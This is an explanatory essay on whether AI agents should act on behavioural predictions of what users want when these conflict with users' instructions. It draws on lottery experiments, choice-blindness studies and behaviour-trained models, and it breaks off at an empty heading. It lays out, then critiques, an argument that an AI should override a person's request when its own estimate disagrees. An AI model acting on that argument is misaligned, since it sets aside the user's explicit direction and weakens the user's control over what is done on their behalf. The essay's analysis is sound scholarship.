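# Can AI Predict What People Want Better Than Their Instructions Say, and Should It Then Obey Them?

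## What the question asks and the argument behind it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision, such as searching, filling in forms and spending money. People direct agents mainly in words, which leave out much of what they want. But an agent can also learn about its user from a record of what that user has bought, booked, clicked on and turned down. With a good enough record, it may predict the user's choices better than it could from the user's instructions. Should it then follow the instructions anyway? The question belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, though doctors, lawyers and butlers faced versions of it long before computers existed.

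In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent follows the instruction exactly and buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have wanted to avoid the layover but never ruled it out.

The agent probably should have known what she wanted, but "what she wanted" can mean several things, and agents that aimed at different meanings would sometimes buy different tickets.

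### Requests, intentions, preferences and welfare

| Term | Meaning | What it might be for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Request (or instruction) | What a person tells the system to do, in words, on a given occasion or as standing guidance | "Buy the cheapest flight" |
| Intention | The result the person has in mind in making the request, whether or not the words capture it | To reach Washington in a fit state without overpaying |
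| Stated preference | What a person says they prefer, in a prompt, a survey or a conversation | "Price matters most to me when I fly" |
| Revealed preference | A preference that an observer attributes to a person on the evidence of their choices | Short journeys, since she has paid extra for them on most past trips |
| Considered preference | What a person would prefer after reflection, with the relevant facts in view | A dearer flight, once she learns that a hotel at the layover would eat up the saving |
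| Welfare | What is good for a person, whether or not they prefer it | Sleep, and enough money left for the rent |

Any two of these can differ. In the flight example, the request differs from the intention, as it does in the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An intention concerns a particular occasion, while stated preferences are usually general, so a woman who says she prefers trains may still intend to fly on the day her father falls ill. A subscriber's stated and revealed preferences differ if he tells a survey that he likes documentaries but spends his evenings watching cooking contests. Another man always pays more for the early flight because he believes early flights run on time. If he is wrong, his revealed preference differs from his considered one, because he would stop preferring early flights if he learned the facts.

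Considered preference and welfare can differ, but they are harder to tell apart because a well-informed person might be expected to want what is good for them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, illustrates the difference with a philosophers' example of someone who devotes their life to counting the blades of grass in a field, at the cost of their health and relationships. More information need not change this person's mind. A smoker's request for cigarettes can match both his intention and his years of daily purchases, even though cigarettes are bad for him. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may also click on a link without benefiting from it, and without the click reflecting their values.

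Gabriel drew similar lines in order to ask what designers should align an AI system with. He lists six candidates, each with a short definition:

- instructions: the agent does what I instruct it to do;
- expressed intentions: it does what I intend it to do;
- revealed preferences: it does what my behaviour reveals I prefer;
- informed preferences: it does what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed;
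- interest or well-being: it does what is best for me, objectively speaking;
- values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Each entry is meant to fix a problem with the one before it. A system can take instructions too literally, so Gabriel considers intentions. Intentions can be misinformed, and nobody can supply them continuously to a system that works at superhuman speed, so he considers behaviour next. People choose badly, which suggests correcting their preferences for error. But a rational and informed person can still want to harm themselves, which suggests looking to their interests instead. One person's interests can conflict with what others are owed, so Gabriel ends up favouring values, in the form of principles that give people some power to direct the system, within limits.

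His list has no separate entry for stated preferences, but it needs one if we want to compare what people write with what they choose. His last entry matters less for the traveller, because her ticket affects hardly anyone else. If she had asked the agent to defraud the airline, it would have had reasons to refuse that didn't depend on what she wanted.

Definitions of alignment often treat these targets as one. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Alignment?* describes the aim as matching "what people actually want", which it explains as our values, rules and intentions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) is more careful in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. He counts an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, though he concedes that "what the operator wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying". His example is an assistant who buys apples because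 he thinks his employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. On Christiano's definition, the assistant is aligned but mistaken. A helper's motives are therefore separate from the accuracy of its estimates. The argument for overriding requests takes good motives for granted and depends on accurate estimates.

### How far to go in doing what someone means

Since the 1960s, programmers have called going beyond the literal words of an instruction "do what I mean", or DWIM. Warren Teitelman gave that name to a package for the programming language Lisp that corrected trivial errors where other systems would stop. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a columnist recalls a later version that let programmers type "DWIM" after a command failed. The machine then tried to correct the command, and succeeded surprisingly often. Critics renamed Teitelman's package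 "Do What Teitelman Means", complaining that it fitted only his own typing mistakes.

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes how much further a system could go on someone's behalf than correcting a typo. In its example, a user tells a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, to cure a patient's cancer.

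At the lowest level, the system has no understanding of human intentions. It may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, and the user has to notice this and veto it. At the next level, which Arbital calls "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike", the system has a general notion that people care about health, so it plans to seal the blood vessels cut during the operation without being told to. At "Do What You Know I Understood", it also models what its users believe and can report where its predictions differ from their expectations. An airline-booking agent at this level would tell the traveller about the layover before paying.

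The next level up is "Do What I Know I Mean", where the system has a psychological model of its users that predicts their behavior and so contains information about their preferences. It can guess that the user wants the cancer cured because they care about the patient. A record of past bookings would be useful at this level. At "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", the system extrapolates and notices when knowing something more might change the user's mind. The top level is extrapolated volition, where the system does what it thinks the user, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as smart as the system.

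On the lower steps, the system fills gaps in the user's instructions. Several tickets at the same price fit the traveller's request, and the agent picks the one she would dislike least. Towards the top, the system's estimate of what the user wants can contradict what the user said. Arbital cautions that in this case, unless people trust the extrapolating model a lot, the system should warn the user rather than do what it thinks the user would have told it to do. A related worry is that users will stop checking a system that is right 99% of the time.

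The hierarchy measures how much a system understands about its user, but not what the system does with that understanding. An agent that understood the traveller extremely well could use that understanding only to write her a better warning. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, an essay from May 2024, uses this distinction to propose a system that learns what people tend to mean by what they say, leaves alone what they want in any deeper sense, and checks before doing anything consequential. The system is modelled on a good employee who feels quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but who wouldn't arrange cover for the next month without asking. The employee holds back because, even if the guess is correct, the boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision.

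That restraint comes close to deference, which means doing what a person asks because they asked, even when one's own estimate of what they want or need favours something else. The opposite is an override, which means acting on such an estimate against the person's request and without their agreement. If the traveller writes "the cheapest, and I don't care how long it takes", and the agent buys the fast flight because she has always paid for speed, that is an override. If she writes only "the cheapest" and the agent spends an extra twenty dollars to spare her a night on an airport floor, it is less clear whether the agent has interpreted her request or set it aside, and people who otherwise agree could disagree about that. The agent would be doing neither if it asked her first.

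### Two claims about knowing better

Two similar-sounding claims about what a system can know need different evidence. The first is that a system can predict what a person wants better from their past behaviour than from general written guidance, such as "keep costs down, but I hate long trips". The person writes such guidance in advance, without knowing which choices will come up, and has to fit many preferences into a sentence or two. The second claim is that a system's prediction can match what a person wants better than a specific order they give now, about the choice in front of them.

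Ellis and Huang found that people's earlier choices between lotteries predicted their later ones slightly better than their written advice to an AI agent did. Their experiment concerns guidance, since participants wrote the advice before they saw the later lotteries. The agent never overrode a participant's instruction to pick a particular lottery.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which a person orders a robot to take some action and the robot decides whether to comply. The person knows her own preferences, but the robot can learn them only from her orders. It does this through inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the goals that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Since the person sometimes orders the wrong thing, a robot that acts on its best estimate of her preferences can serve her better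 than one that always obeys, as long as its model of her is correct.

A specific order can reflect facts that no record contains. A traveller who has always paid for speed may ask for the cheapest flight today because she lost her job last week, or because her sister lives in the city where the layover is. An order can also contain a slip that careful guidance would not, such as the wrong month. So a finding that behaviour predicts what people want better than guidance does would not directly measure how often behaviour would predict it better than an order.

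### The argument for overriding requests

With the terms in place, the case for letting a system override a request runs as follows.

1. A request is imperfect evidence of what a person wants.
2. A model with data on a person's behaviour can predict their choices better than their words allow.
3. What the model predicts is what the person really wants.
4. Acting on the better estimate gives the person a better result.
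5. A helper should do what gives the person the better result, even against the request.

Therefore, where the model's estimate and the request disagree, the system should override the request.

The conclusion follows from the five premises, so anyone alarmed by it has to say which premise is false. Milli and colleagues defend parts of the argument but not all of it. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

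Premise 1 is the mildest. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants artificial agents to take instructions extremely literally. That consensus would make little sense if requests were perfect evidence of what people want.

Premise 2 requires only that the predictions be better than what the system could get from the person's words, so they need not be good. Much of the premise's appeal comes from behaviour-trained models, which are language models that developers have trained further on records of human choices, surveys or psychological experiments. A current example is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) present in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. It predicts individuals' answers and choices more accurately than the leading general-purpose models they compared it with.

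Such a model predicts what someone will pick. Premise 3 treats that prediction as a finding about what they "really" want, which could mean their intention, their considered preference or something closer to their welfare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects even a weaker step. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those things but the wrong target in themselves.

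Premise 4 moves from knowledge to outcomes. It requires the estimate to be better in cases where it disagrees with the request, rather than on average, because an override changes something only in those cases. The premise can fail through misspecification, an error in the system's model of what people can want or how they choose. For example, an agent that models travellers as caring only about price and duration will treat a request for a long layover in the city where the traveller's sister lives as a mistake.

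Premise 5 is a moral claim, and no amount of predictive accuracy could establish it. It raises the old dispute over paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, and AI developers already have to take some position on that dispute. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, says that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following" and should reflect care for people's deep interests and intentions. It also tells Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. An agent can easily do both when the traveller requests the ticket that it estimates is best for her. Premise 5 specifies which ticket the agent should buy when she requests a different one.

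## What people fail to say in their instructions

A request can be imperfect evidence of what someone wants for several reasons, and past behaviour helps with only some of them. The traveller may not have mentioned the layover because she assumed nobody would book one that long. She may not have been able to say how much an hour of her time is worth in dollars. Or she may have been wrong about how much price matters to her. An agent with common sense could fix the first problem without knowing anything about her. For the other two, it would need to learn about her, and her past choices might help.

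### Unspoken assumptions

People normally leave things out of what they say, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes in its review of the linguistics. They count on listeners to supply the rest, which usually works and saves time. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models fill in what a prompt leaves out. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent responses remain possible. In their example, a developer builds a trip adviser and tells it what tone to use, what to ask users and to stay out of bookings, but doesn't mention visas or weather. Someone who asks for a week in China in July may then get an itinerary that says nothing about visas and be turned away at the border.

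The team collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), then wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. Models from 2024 and early 2025 met 41.1% of the unstated requirements more than 98% of the time. They did best on format, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and much worse on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). Later models probably guess more of the unstated requirements. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem for the models tested, because their accuracy fell by up to 19% as the list grew.

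Conditional requirements are also the ones people are most likely to forget, since nobody thinks about visas until a trip needs one. The traveller objects to long layovers, for example, but it would not have occurred to her to say so on a route with direct flights. Premise 1 is plainly true of such omissions, and they give an agent no reason to prefer a personal record to a request. Almost every traveller shares her objection, so an agent can fill the gap with general knowledge about travellers.

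### Wants that are hard to put into words

Economists who study AI agents compare a prompt to an incomplete contract, since nobody can write instructions for every contingency. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry, once as buyer and once as seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. Every participant had the same goal of capturing as much of that sum as possible, and could test a draft prompt in as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting it.

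The results still varied at least as much as when people haggled with each other directly. The text of the prompts accounted for 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%, although the agents never learned who had written their instructions. Imas and colleagues call the underlying skill "machine fluency". Because they assigned the goal, none of the variation can come from people wanting different things. Some of it may come from differences in how well people haggle rather than how well they say what they want.

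People also find it hard to describe their own tastes. The traveller could choose between two actual tickets in seconds, but to tell an agent how she feels about layovers, she would have to say how much she would pay to avoid each hour of waiting. She would then have to explain that this amount goes up at night, goes down if the airport has a decent lounge, and stops applying above a certain fare.

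### Limited insight into one's own reasons

People may also describe themselves wrongly. The classic paper on this, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), reports a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

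In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate at which students gave the words the pairs were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given that answer, students said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices mostly by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice, so the explanations are right when the theory happens to be right.

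Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they know the decision process itself. Someone instructing an agent may not need either kind of knowledge, since a traveller can ask for an aisle seat without knowing why she prefers one.

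Later experiments seem to show that people can lose track of what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught the swap at once in 13% of the 354 manipulated trials, and in no more than 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. Participants defended the wrong face with as much confidence and detail as their real choices, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

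Others have since found the same effect with different materials. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that people in an earlier experiment on moral attitudes noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI-written answers and then, on four trials each, showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining how Lucifer came to share a name with the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the swapped answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

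But people who say nothing may still have noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues asked 41 participants to choose between pairs of colour photographs on a screen, swapped eight of each person's choices, and tracked their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and 92% in all once the researchers had explained the trick and asked which trials it had affected. They rarely picked a trial without a swap. Their pupils had widened even at swaps they didn't report at the time. Many said they had assumed that they pressed the wrong key or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. With black-and-white faces, which were closer to those used in the original experiments, 23 participants reported 60% at the time and 72% in all, so more of those swaps may have gone unnoticed.

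Even people who accept a swapped choice may still express their original preferences. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) analysed the explanations of participants who had missed swaps in their investment and pension choices. It found that 62% of these explanations were consistent with the person's initial preferences, while 20% implied a significant change.

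Choice blindness gives only weak support for overriding people's requests, because it concerns what people say after they have chosen, and instructions are given beforehand. And if someone will accept either of two photographs, their original choice was weak evidence of a lasting preference. The experiments are therefore a reason to doubt records of behaviour, as well as people's words, as evidence of what they want.

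A more relevant test is whether people can say how much they care about each feature of what they're choosing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with each option described by nine attributes. They then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement in pattern, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

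About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high without those participants. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Still, the results for homes are well above the range of 0.40 to 0.70 that *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives for earlier work. The result for films falls within that range. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out that participant's weights, and these observers did clearly worse than the participants. People evidently knew something about their preferences that other people could not work out from their choices, although a well-fitted statistical model can extract more from 100 choices than a human observer can.

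*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found that people misjudge what makes them want AI help drafting an email. Fifty people who handle email at work compared pairs of scenarios and picked the one in which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. The effort a reply would take predicted their choices best and urgency did not predict them, yet participants ranked urgency first in a survey afterwards. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly worse than weighing all four features equally (58.9%), while weights taken from their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

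Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average, where 1 is most important. Their mistake was to overrate urgency, and they made it more often in general statements than in particular ones. They mentioned time pressure in 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing and in 66% of their survey answers, which is roughly what one would expect if people fall back on a plausible theory when asked for a general account.

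### Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries

Ranking four features limits what people can say about their preferences. Ellis and Huang, whose traveller has been the running example so far, instead let people write whatever they liked and compared what they wrote with what they did. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and analysed 267 of the 296 who finished, excluding those whose prompts were uninformative or contained pasted text.

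Each subject first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent, which would choose for them in new problems of the same kind. They could look at their earlier choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. They earned a bonus based on one randomly selected decision, either their own or an agent's, so they had reason to choose honestly and to write a useful prompt.

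Ellis and Huang gave one agent a subject's first 13 choices and another agent the prompt, then had both predict the new choices. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the prediction relied on | Share of new choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
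| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically significant and appeared on both easy and hard problems. The 65% baseline is high because most people make many of the choices the same way. Over that baseline, the prompts added six points and the choices added nine, so people's own words conveyed about two-thirds as much useful information as their behaviour. The standard model, a formula with a parameter for how much a person dislikes risk and an allowance for error, predicted just as well from behaviour as the language model did.

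An agent that saw only two of a subject's choices matched the prompt's accuracy if those choices came from the harder problems. With two choices from the easy problems, its accuracy was only 68%. Nearly everyone answers an easy problem the same way, so the answer reveals little about the person who gave it. A traveller's bookings would be similarly uninformative if most of them were on routes with only one sensible flight.

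The human prompts seem to have done worse because most subjects didn't manage to put their preferences about risk into words, not because language is a poor medium for them. The AI-written prompts were also just text, and they did about as well as the choices themselves. They averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the human ones. Words like "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in the human prompts, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in the AI's. Ellis and Huang also found that the gap between the two agents was smaller for subjects whose prompts resembled the AI's. This is weaker support, because similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

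The results differed widely from person to person. Choices predicted better than prompts for 46% of subjects, prompts predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this split must be noise, because with only 13 problems to predict, one lucky guess could put an agent ahead. But part of it follows a pattern economists have known since the 1950s.

#### Allais-type patterns

The standard theory of choice under risk, expected utility theory, assumes that people assign a value to each outcome, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that break this rule. Six of the 13 problems in each half of the experiment tested for such choices. To see how, take prizes of $30 and $40 for illustration, with one of the sets of probabilities that Ellis and Huang used:

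- A is $30 for certain, and B is an 80% chance of $40.
- C is a 25% chance of $30, and D is a 20% chance of $40.

C and D are A and B with both probabilities divided by four. If *u* is the value a person puts on a prize, and winning nothing has a value of zero, then someone who prefers A to B must have *u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(40). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.2 × *u*(40), so the same person should prefer C to D. Yet many people choose A and then D, a pattern economists call the common ratio effect.

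A related test, for the common consequence effect, replaces B with a 20% chance of $40, a 75% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of nothing. A and the new lottery share a 75% chance of $30, and replacing that shared part with nothing turns the pair into C and D. Under the theory, a part that both options share shouldn't affect the choice between them, but people often switch here too. In both tests, some people switch in the opposite direction, and Ellis and Huang counted those reversals as well.

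A subject could show up to four such effects in the first half. For the quarter who showed none, the choices and the prompt predicted about equally well. With each additional effect, the prompt's accuracy fell by 4.1 points and the choices' accuracy by only 2.6, so the advantage of choices was about six points larger at four effects than at none.

One explanation Ellis and Huang offer is that these subjects have more complicated preferences to describe. An agent told "I'm cautious" would pick A and C, and one told "I go for the bigger prize" would pick B and D. Someone who takes A and D would have to write that they will accept a smaller prize if it is certain, but that when neither prize is certain, they care more about the size of the prize than about a few points of probability. Few people think of themselves in those terms, even when their choices fit that description.

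#### Which source to rely on

Subjects mostly couldn't tell which source served them better. After writing their prompts, they had to choose which agent to delegate to. Among those whose two agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most chose the agent they believed would do better, so their mistakes came largely from wrong beliefs. Those who picked the agent with the prompt expected it to be the more accurate one, but on average it was less accurate. Asking users which source to rely on would therefore not have helped much.

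The agents based on choices disagreed with those based on prompts in about a quarter of cases. Ellis and Huang also tested a single agent that had both sources. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. They connect this difference to training, since Anthropic's method explicitly prioritizes goals that a user states.

The figures for Claude also imply how often each source was right when the two disagreed. Each problem has only two options, so exactly one source is right in each disagreement. The sources disagreed in 25% of cases and the choices led by three points overall, so the choices must have been right in about 56% of the disagreements and the prompt in about 44%. That advantage is a slim basis for setting aside what someone wrote.

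### What the experiment leaves open

The three-point gain comes from a single domain that favours choices over instructions. The screen showed everything relevant to each lottery, and the second set of problems closely resembled the first. Nothing happened to the subjects between the two sets that might have changed their minds. Their prompts were short, and no agent asked them a follow-up question. Ellis and Huang point to harder settings, including those with present bias (the pull of immediate rewards), where it may be unclear which of a person's preferences counts as the true one. Models trained on the behaviour of very many people might widen the gap, but they would still be predicting the same kind of thing.

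A deeper limit is that the experiment cannot show that a person's order was mistaken and the prediction correct. A subject's pick of a lottery in the second half is the closest thing in the experiment to a specific order, and the scoring counts it as correct by definition. An agent that knew the subject's past choices failed to predict 26% of these picks. If it had seen each pick and overridden those it failed to predict, the experiment would have scored every override as an error. Yet some of the picks may have been slips. On the easy problems, where one lottery is plainly better, the agent was right 99% of the time, and the remaining 1% may have been subjects clicking the wrong button. The scoring counts those as the agent's errors too.

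For premise 2, the experiment supports the modest claim that, in a stable setting, a few informative choices can be slightly better than a paragraph of someone's general advice at predicting what that person will pick. Lai and colleagues found a gap of similar size with emails. Neither study compared behaviour with a person's request about the specific option in front of them.

### What words convey and past choices do not

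A request that differs from someone's past choices can reflect new circumstances. For example, a traveller who has always paid for faster flights may ask for the cheapest one because she has lost her job. An agent that treated her request as an inaccurate statement of her usual preference would misjudge what she wants.

People can also give reasons in words, and from a reason an agent can learn how far a preference extends. Suppose two men have identical records of booking aisle seats for ten years, one because of a bad knee and the other because he likes to get off the plane quickly. When an airline offers a window seat with extra legroom, the first man may want it and the second won't. The agent would have learned more from one sentence of explanation by either man than from another ten years of his bookings. Ellis and Huang grant at the outset that a stated preference can in principle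 be as precise as its author likes, whereas a limited number of choices will usually fit many different preferences.

*Show or Tell?* (2020), which compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by explanation, found that language conveyed more precise information when teacher and learner perceived the same things. Explanations depended much more on this shared perception than demonstrations did, but demonstrations left the learner to work out the reason behind each action. The study suggests starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then adding specific corrections in words. An agent following this approach would treat past bookings as the background and today's request as the correction.

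A person's instructions differ most from predictions based on their past choices when they change their mind. Suppose a man who has ordered wine with dinner for twenty years gives up drinking on Monday, and on Tuesday he tells his agent to order sparkling water. A model fitted to his past orders would treat the request as a likely error, whether he had quit for good or tapped the wrong item on the menu. Another twenty years of past orders would make the model more confident that he wants wine, but they would contain no information about his decision on Monday.

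## How well models trained on human behaviour predict individuals

The agents in Ellis and Huang's experiment were general-purpose language models that read a handful of one person's choices. A behaviour-trained model has also learned from other people's choices, sometimes millions of them, so it might predict that person better from the same handful. For example, a traveller's agent could combine her bookings with what it has learned about people who book in similar ways. Premise 2 depends on how well this works for a particular person, which is harder to establish than it appears from the headline figures.

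### Training a model on recorded choices

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in ordinary text. To make it predict behaviour, they then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, here transcripts of what people did. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents 160 psychology experiments as transcripts, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In one experiment, participants have to learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions, then describes each tree in turn and records which key the participant pressed to plant or reject it and how many points they earned.

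Before each recorded key press, the model assigns a probability to every key the participant could press. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the key the participant pressed. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Binz and colleagues counted only the penalties for key presses, so that the model would learn to predict participants rather than the wording of the instructions. They left the original model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to about 0.15% of the original number. They called the result Centaur, and *Nature* published the study in 2025.

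Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for unmodified Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the key the person pressed, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialist models. It beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. However, Centaur had some information about each test participant, because its input included the person's earlier choices in the session.

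The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data. Centaur had learned one task as a story about spaceships, and it still predicted people better than unmodified Llama when the story was about magic carpets, or when a game offered three options instead of two. It also beat Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, although people's answers there were much harder for both models to predict. Centaur gave the actual answers in that test a probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

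### Whether Centaur uses the instructions

A model could predict key presses fairly well without understanding the task, for example by picking up that some people tend to repeat the same key and others tend to alternate. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, looked for shortcuts like these by altering the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In one version they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. In another they deleted the instructions, and in a third they kept only the sequence of key presses.

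A participant told to press J would press J, so a model that used instructions to predict people should have predicted J. Centaur instead kept predicting the original choices, and did so better than the specialist psychological models on all four tasks. Given only the key presses, it still beat those models on two of the four. It did worse with every altered transcript than with the intact ones, so it was using some of the missing information. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand the instructions.

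The J test resembles an override in that Centaur's predictions followed a record of behaviour rather than a new instruction that conflicted with it. But the test is a slightly unfair measure of Centaur, because the rest of the transcript still showed the person pressing other keys as well as J, which is good evidence that they were ignoring the instruction. When a user asks for the cheapest flight for the first time, an agent has no such evidence that she doesn't mean it.

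Liu and Ding say that their result does not invalidate the general approach, and later work supports them. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data, then removed different parts of the transcripts in about thirty experiments. When they hid the options and the outcome of each choice but kept the key presses, the models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned to use and predicted worse than chance. The sequence of key presses therefore cannot explain most of the models' accuracy.

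Oh and Gobet also found that all fourteen models beat the best model without behavioural training when predicting new participants in experiments from the training data, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. An agent that books travel, answers email and orders dinner will often face choices unlike those in its training data, so its accuracy on new kinds of choice matters more than its accuracy on new people.

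### Chiron and BehaviorBench

Centaur learned mostly from laboratory games. Chiron, which Ye and colleagues released in November 2026, draws on a wider range of material, including questionnaires, essays, social media posts and the published results of social science experiments. Its training and test data together contain 288,307 records of individuals. In training, the researchers show the model part of a person's record and score its predictions of the withheld answers. For example, the model might be given someone's answers to questions about family and work and have to predict how justifiable that person considers cheating on taxes.

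Across 29 domains, Chiron correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of the withheld answers, while three leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, predicted between 39.3% and 41.8%. Chiron came first in 28 of the domains, which shows that training on behaviour can make a model better at predicting individuals. But in the four domains that the researchers had kept out of the prediction training, Chiron's lead over the best of the other models shrank to 2.1 percentage points (39.1% against 37.0%).

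An exact match is a strict standard, since predicting 4 when someone answers 5 counts as an error. Still, a model that gets about half the answers wrong is an unreliable guide to what any one person will say. Chiron also estimates personality traits, values and moods from what people write. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.390 with people's own reports, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for the leading general-purpose models. This means Chiron's estimates account for about 15% of the differences between people in those reports. Ye and colleagues add that Chiron treats a record as a static snapshot and doesn't use dates to separate lasting traits from passing states. The order of events matters when someone has recently changed a habit, such as a man who gave up wine on Monday.

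An earlier model, Be.FM, was trained on experiments, surveys and research literature. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three kinds of material to test such models, and compares 20 models. It scores predictions in two ways. Individual scores measure whether a prediction matches the person it is about. Distributional scores measure whether the predictions as a whole are distributed like people's answers, regardless of who gave which answer. An airline can use the distribution to decide how many vegetarian meals to load, but needs individual predictions to give each passenger the right meal.

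On BehaviorBench, Centaur ranked second at predicting distributions of responses and 18th at predicting individuals. General-purpose models were weak on distributions because their predictions varied too little from person to person, but one of them, Claude Opus 5, ranked first on individuals. Given a person's other answers to a 50-question personality test, even the best model predicted the missing answer correctly only 49.0% of the time. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on behavioural data, distributional scores improved by 46% to 63% and individual scores by 4% to 12%. Training on behaviour evidently teaches a model more about how people vary than about where any one person falls within that variation. BehaviorBench did not include Chiron, which probably does better on individuals because its training rewards it for completing one person's record.

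### Models of named individuals

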